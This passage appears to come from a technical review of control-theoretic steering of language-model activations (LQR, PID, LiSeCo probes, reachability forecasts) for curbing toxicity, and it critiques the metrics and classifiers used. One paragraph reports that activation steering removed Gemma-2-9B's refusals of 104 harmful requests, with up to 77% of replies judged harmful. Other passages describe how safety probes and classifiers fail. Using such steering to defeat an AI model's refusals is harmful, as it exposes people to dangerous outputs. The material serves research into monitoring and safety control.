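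The two methods that measure the error use the same targets, so the difference in their results suggests planning ahead helps, though hardly at all in the largest model. PID steering with precomputed vectors brought no improvement on Qwen-2.5-14B, and on Gemma-2-2B it did worse than a simpler mean-difference method (0.50%). Adding a fixed vector came close to Activation-LQR on Qwen-2.5-14B, with 0.16%, but cut the model's MMLU accuracy from 79% to 61%, while Activation-LQR left it at 79%.

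Activation-LQR reduced general performance more when the aim was truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it raised Qwen-2.5-32B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 55% to 85%, but MMLU accuracy fell from 83% to 75%. For Llama-3-8B, it scored only slightly higher than PID with measured error, 63.6% to 63.0%.

### Control of the state and control of the text

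LQR is optimal only for the linear approximation, but Skifstad and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the real, nonlinear network can deviate from the planned path. The deviation is at most the starting deviation plus the errors of the linear approximation at each layer, each multiplied by how much the controlled layers amplify it. The theorem assumes smooth layers and a known limit on their curvature. A corollary gives the same kind of bound for the feature strength $v_k^\top z_k$, a linear readout of the state. The bound held at every layer in ten runs on Gemma-2-2B, but Skifstad and colleagues estimated the curvature from samples, so the calculated bound doesn't cover the worst case.

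Neither result limits the probability of any text. This mattered in one of their experiments, which used steering to make chat models answer 104 harmful requests that they normally refuse. Gemma-2-9B refused all of the requests without steering and none with Activation-LQR, but a separate classifier labeled only 14% of the steered replies as harmful answers. In most cases the model had stopped refusing without fulfilling the request. Steering every token position rather than only the last raised the figure to 77%.

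### Keeping a conversation out of a set

Safety often requires the opposite of reaching a target: the system must stay out of an unwanted set, whatever a user does. Soatto and colleagues formulate this as a contest between two inputs. The user types $u$, the bot's designer adds a correcting input $v$, and sampling contributes noise $n$:

$$x(k+1) = F\big(x(k), u(k), v(k)\big) + n(k)$$

Let $\tau$ be the number of turns until the conversation enters the toxic set. An adversary tries to minimize the expected value of $\tau$, while the designer tries to increase it with as little interference as possible. If each turn has a 1% probability of leading into the set, regardless of earlier turns, entry takes 100 turns on average. A correction that lowers the probability to 0.1% extends the average to 1,000 turns but doesn't rule out entry.

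The printed objective doesn't match this description, because it maximizes the cost of intervening. The cost also has a weight of $e^{\phi(x)} - 1$, where $\phi(x)$ is about 0 for tame text and 1 for toxic text, so needless corrections to tame text cost nothing. An objective closer to the stated aim would be

$$\max_v \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\tau - c\sum_{k<\tau} \big\|F(x,u,v) - F(x,u,0)\big\|^2\Big]$$

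with $c > 0$ as the price of changing what the bot would otherwise have done.

In such a problem, every candidate correction has to be judged against the adversary's best response to it. Soatto and colleagues don't expect anyone to solve this for current chatbots without further assumptions, such as linear dynamics and a quadratic cost. Activation-LQR makes both assumptions, but it doesn't include an adversary.

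A simpler approach is to constrain the hidden state at each layer separately, as Cheng and Amo Alonso (2024), in *LiSeCo*, do. They train a linear probe for each layer, with weights $w$, that estimates the probability that a text is toxic as $\sigma(w^\top h)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Whenever the estimate exceeds a limit $p$, the controller adds the shortest vector that brings it down to $p$:

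$$u = \frac{\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - w^\top h}{\|w\|^2}\,w$$

If $w^\top h = 2$, the probe estimates a probability of 88%. With $\|w\| = 0.5$, the controller must add a vector of length 4 to lower the estimate to 50%, or one of length 14.6 to lower it to 0.5%. If the estimate is already below the limit, the controller adds nothing.

The probe's reading is then certain to be within the limit, which Cheng and Amo Alonso confirmed on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B. Stricter limits gave fewer toxic and negative continuations, but even extreme limits didn't eliminate them. The text would also stay within the limit only if the probe were right about every hidden state the model can reach, which Cheng and Amo Alonso acknowledge is rarely the case.

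In their test on switching from English to Spanish, a language classifier gave Gemma-2-2B's continuations an average 91% probability of being Spanish on text like the probes' training data. This fell to 61% on proceedings of the European Parliament, where the model often wrote French or Portuguese, and to 29% on computer code. The formula still satisfies the probe on such text, but the probe's reading no longer corresponds to the language of the output. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B stayed at about 99% on the parliamentary text and around 90% on code.

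### Acting before it is too late

Correcting each layer on its own ignores where the system is heading. For example, suppose a state doubles at every step, $z(k+1) = 2z(k) + u(k)$, with inputs between −1 and 1, and failure means $z \geq 4$. From $z = 1.5$, applying the strongest correction, $u = -1$, at every step still gives 2, then 3, then 5. Failure is unavoidable from any state above 1, even when it is many steps away. Control theorists call the set of such states the backward reachable set of the failure set, or the backward reachable tube if failure may occur at any time up to the horizon. The tube depends on the allowed inputs, since without any input every positive state leads to failure.

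Soatto and colleagues proposed a probabilistic version for chatbots: simulate continuations of an unfinished sentence, estimate the chance of a toxic ending, and intervene early. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, train a small network to make such a forecast from a single hidden state. The state is the vector of the latest token at layer 20, and one step of time is now one token, not one layer. A classifier $c$ for offensive language scores the text after each token, and the value of a state is the worst score still to come under greedy decoding:

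$$V(z_t) = \min_{\tau \in [t,T]} \big(0.5 - c(\text{text up to } \tau)\big)$$

A value of zero or less means that the reply will become offensive without steering. States with these values form the tube without control, so the tube includes states from which steering could still prevent an offensive reply. When the value is below a chosen threshold, the controller samples vectors up to a maximum length $R$ and adds the one that gives the highest predicted value.

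By the injectivity result, an unsteered state almost surely identifies the text so far, and therefore its greedy continuation. A steered state alone doesn't identify the continuation, because the next tokens also depend on the hidden states at earlier positions. The forecast is therefore least reliable when the controller uses it to choose a correction.

The version trained to predict the worst future score flagged 98% of Llama-2-7B's offensive replies, but also 25% of its acceptable ones. A version trained only on the score of the finished reply flagged 96% of the offensive replies and 16% of the acceptable ones. About 14% of this model's replies on BeaverTails, the main test set, were offensive. At that rate, about 61% of the first version's alarms would be false. Some of these may come from how the test counts errors. If the classifier rates a reply as offensive halfway through and acceptable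 at the end, it belongs in the tube but counts as safe in the test.

Karnik and Bansal report that the first version gives warning 7 to 10 tokens in advance. But their table lists the position of the first flagged token, which averaged between 7 and 12 for the five models, not its distance from the offensive passage. By that measure, a monitor that flagged every text immediately would score best.

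For prompts that led to offensive replies without steering, the same version made the following shares acceptable:

| Model | Best earlier method | Karnik and Bansal | Maximum length $R$ | Longest natural state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 33% | 85% | 100 | 80 |
| Llama-2-7B | 48% | 73% | 120 | 3,024 |
| Ministral-8B | 38% | 69% | 80 | 218 |
| Falcon-7B | 30% | 54% | 120 | 117.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 40% | 67% | 4,000 | 14,144 |

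The controller picks the permitted vector with the highest value, not the shortest one that works, although Karnik and Bansal describe these interventions as minimal. In Qwen2-1.5B and Falcon-7B, the permitted vectors can be longer than any hidden state they measured, which is enough to replace the state altogether. Replies also became less related to their prompts. In one example, steering Llama-2-7B turned a passage about sexual violence into one about being in the shoes of a "5000mm snowstorm".

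### Errors in the classifier

In these experiments, the same classifier defines the unwanted set, supplies the training targets and scores the results. If it misses a kind of harm, the forecast won't predict that harm, the controller won't avoid it, and the test won't count it. The classifier learned to recognize offensive language from tweets, so it may pass polite instructions for a crime. It also flagged harmless text as unsafe, including a grammatical explanation of a swear word.

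Choosing the best of many candidates makes such errors worse. Suppose the value network wrongly rates 1% of bad candidates as safe. If the controller samples 100 bad candidates, there is a 63% chance that the network rates at least one as safe, in which case the controller will choose a candidate that only looks safe.

In the PID experiments on Llama-3-8B, the measured effect of steering depended on the judge. Toxicity fell eightfold, from 5.80% to 0.72%, when measured by a toxicity classifier. It fell by a factor of about 3.4, from 15.0% to 4.4%, when a language model judged the same task.

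Soatto and colleagues argue that a bot trained only on non-toxic text will recognize toxic text less reliably, which gives an adversary more ways to attack it. They conclude that the bot should be trained on as much toxic text as possible. A separate classifier can provide the same benefit without training the text-generating model on material that might make it more likely to produce toxic text.
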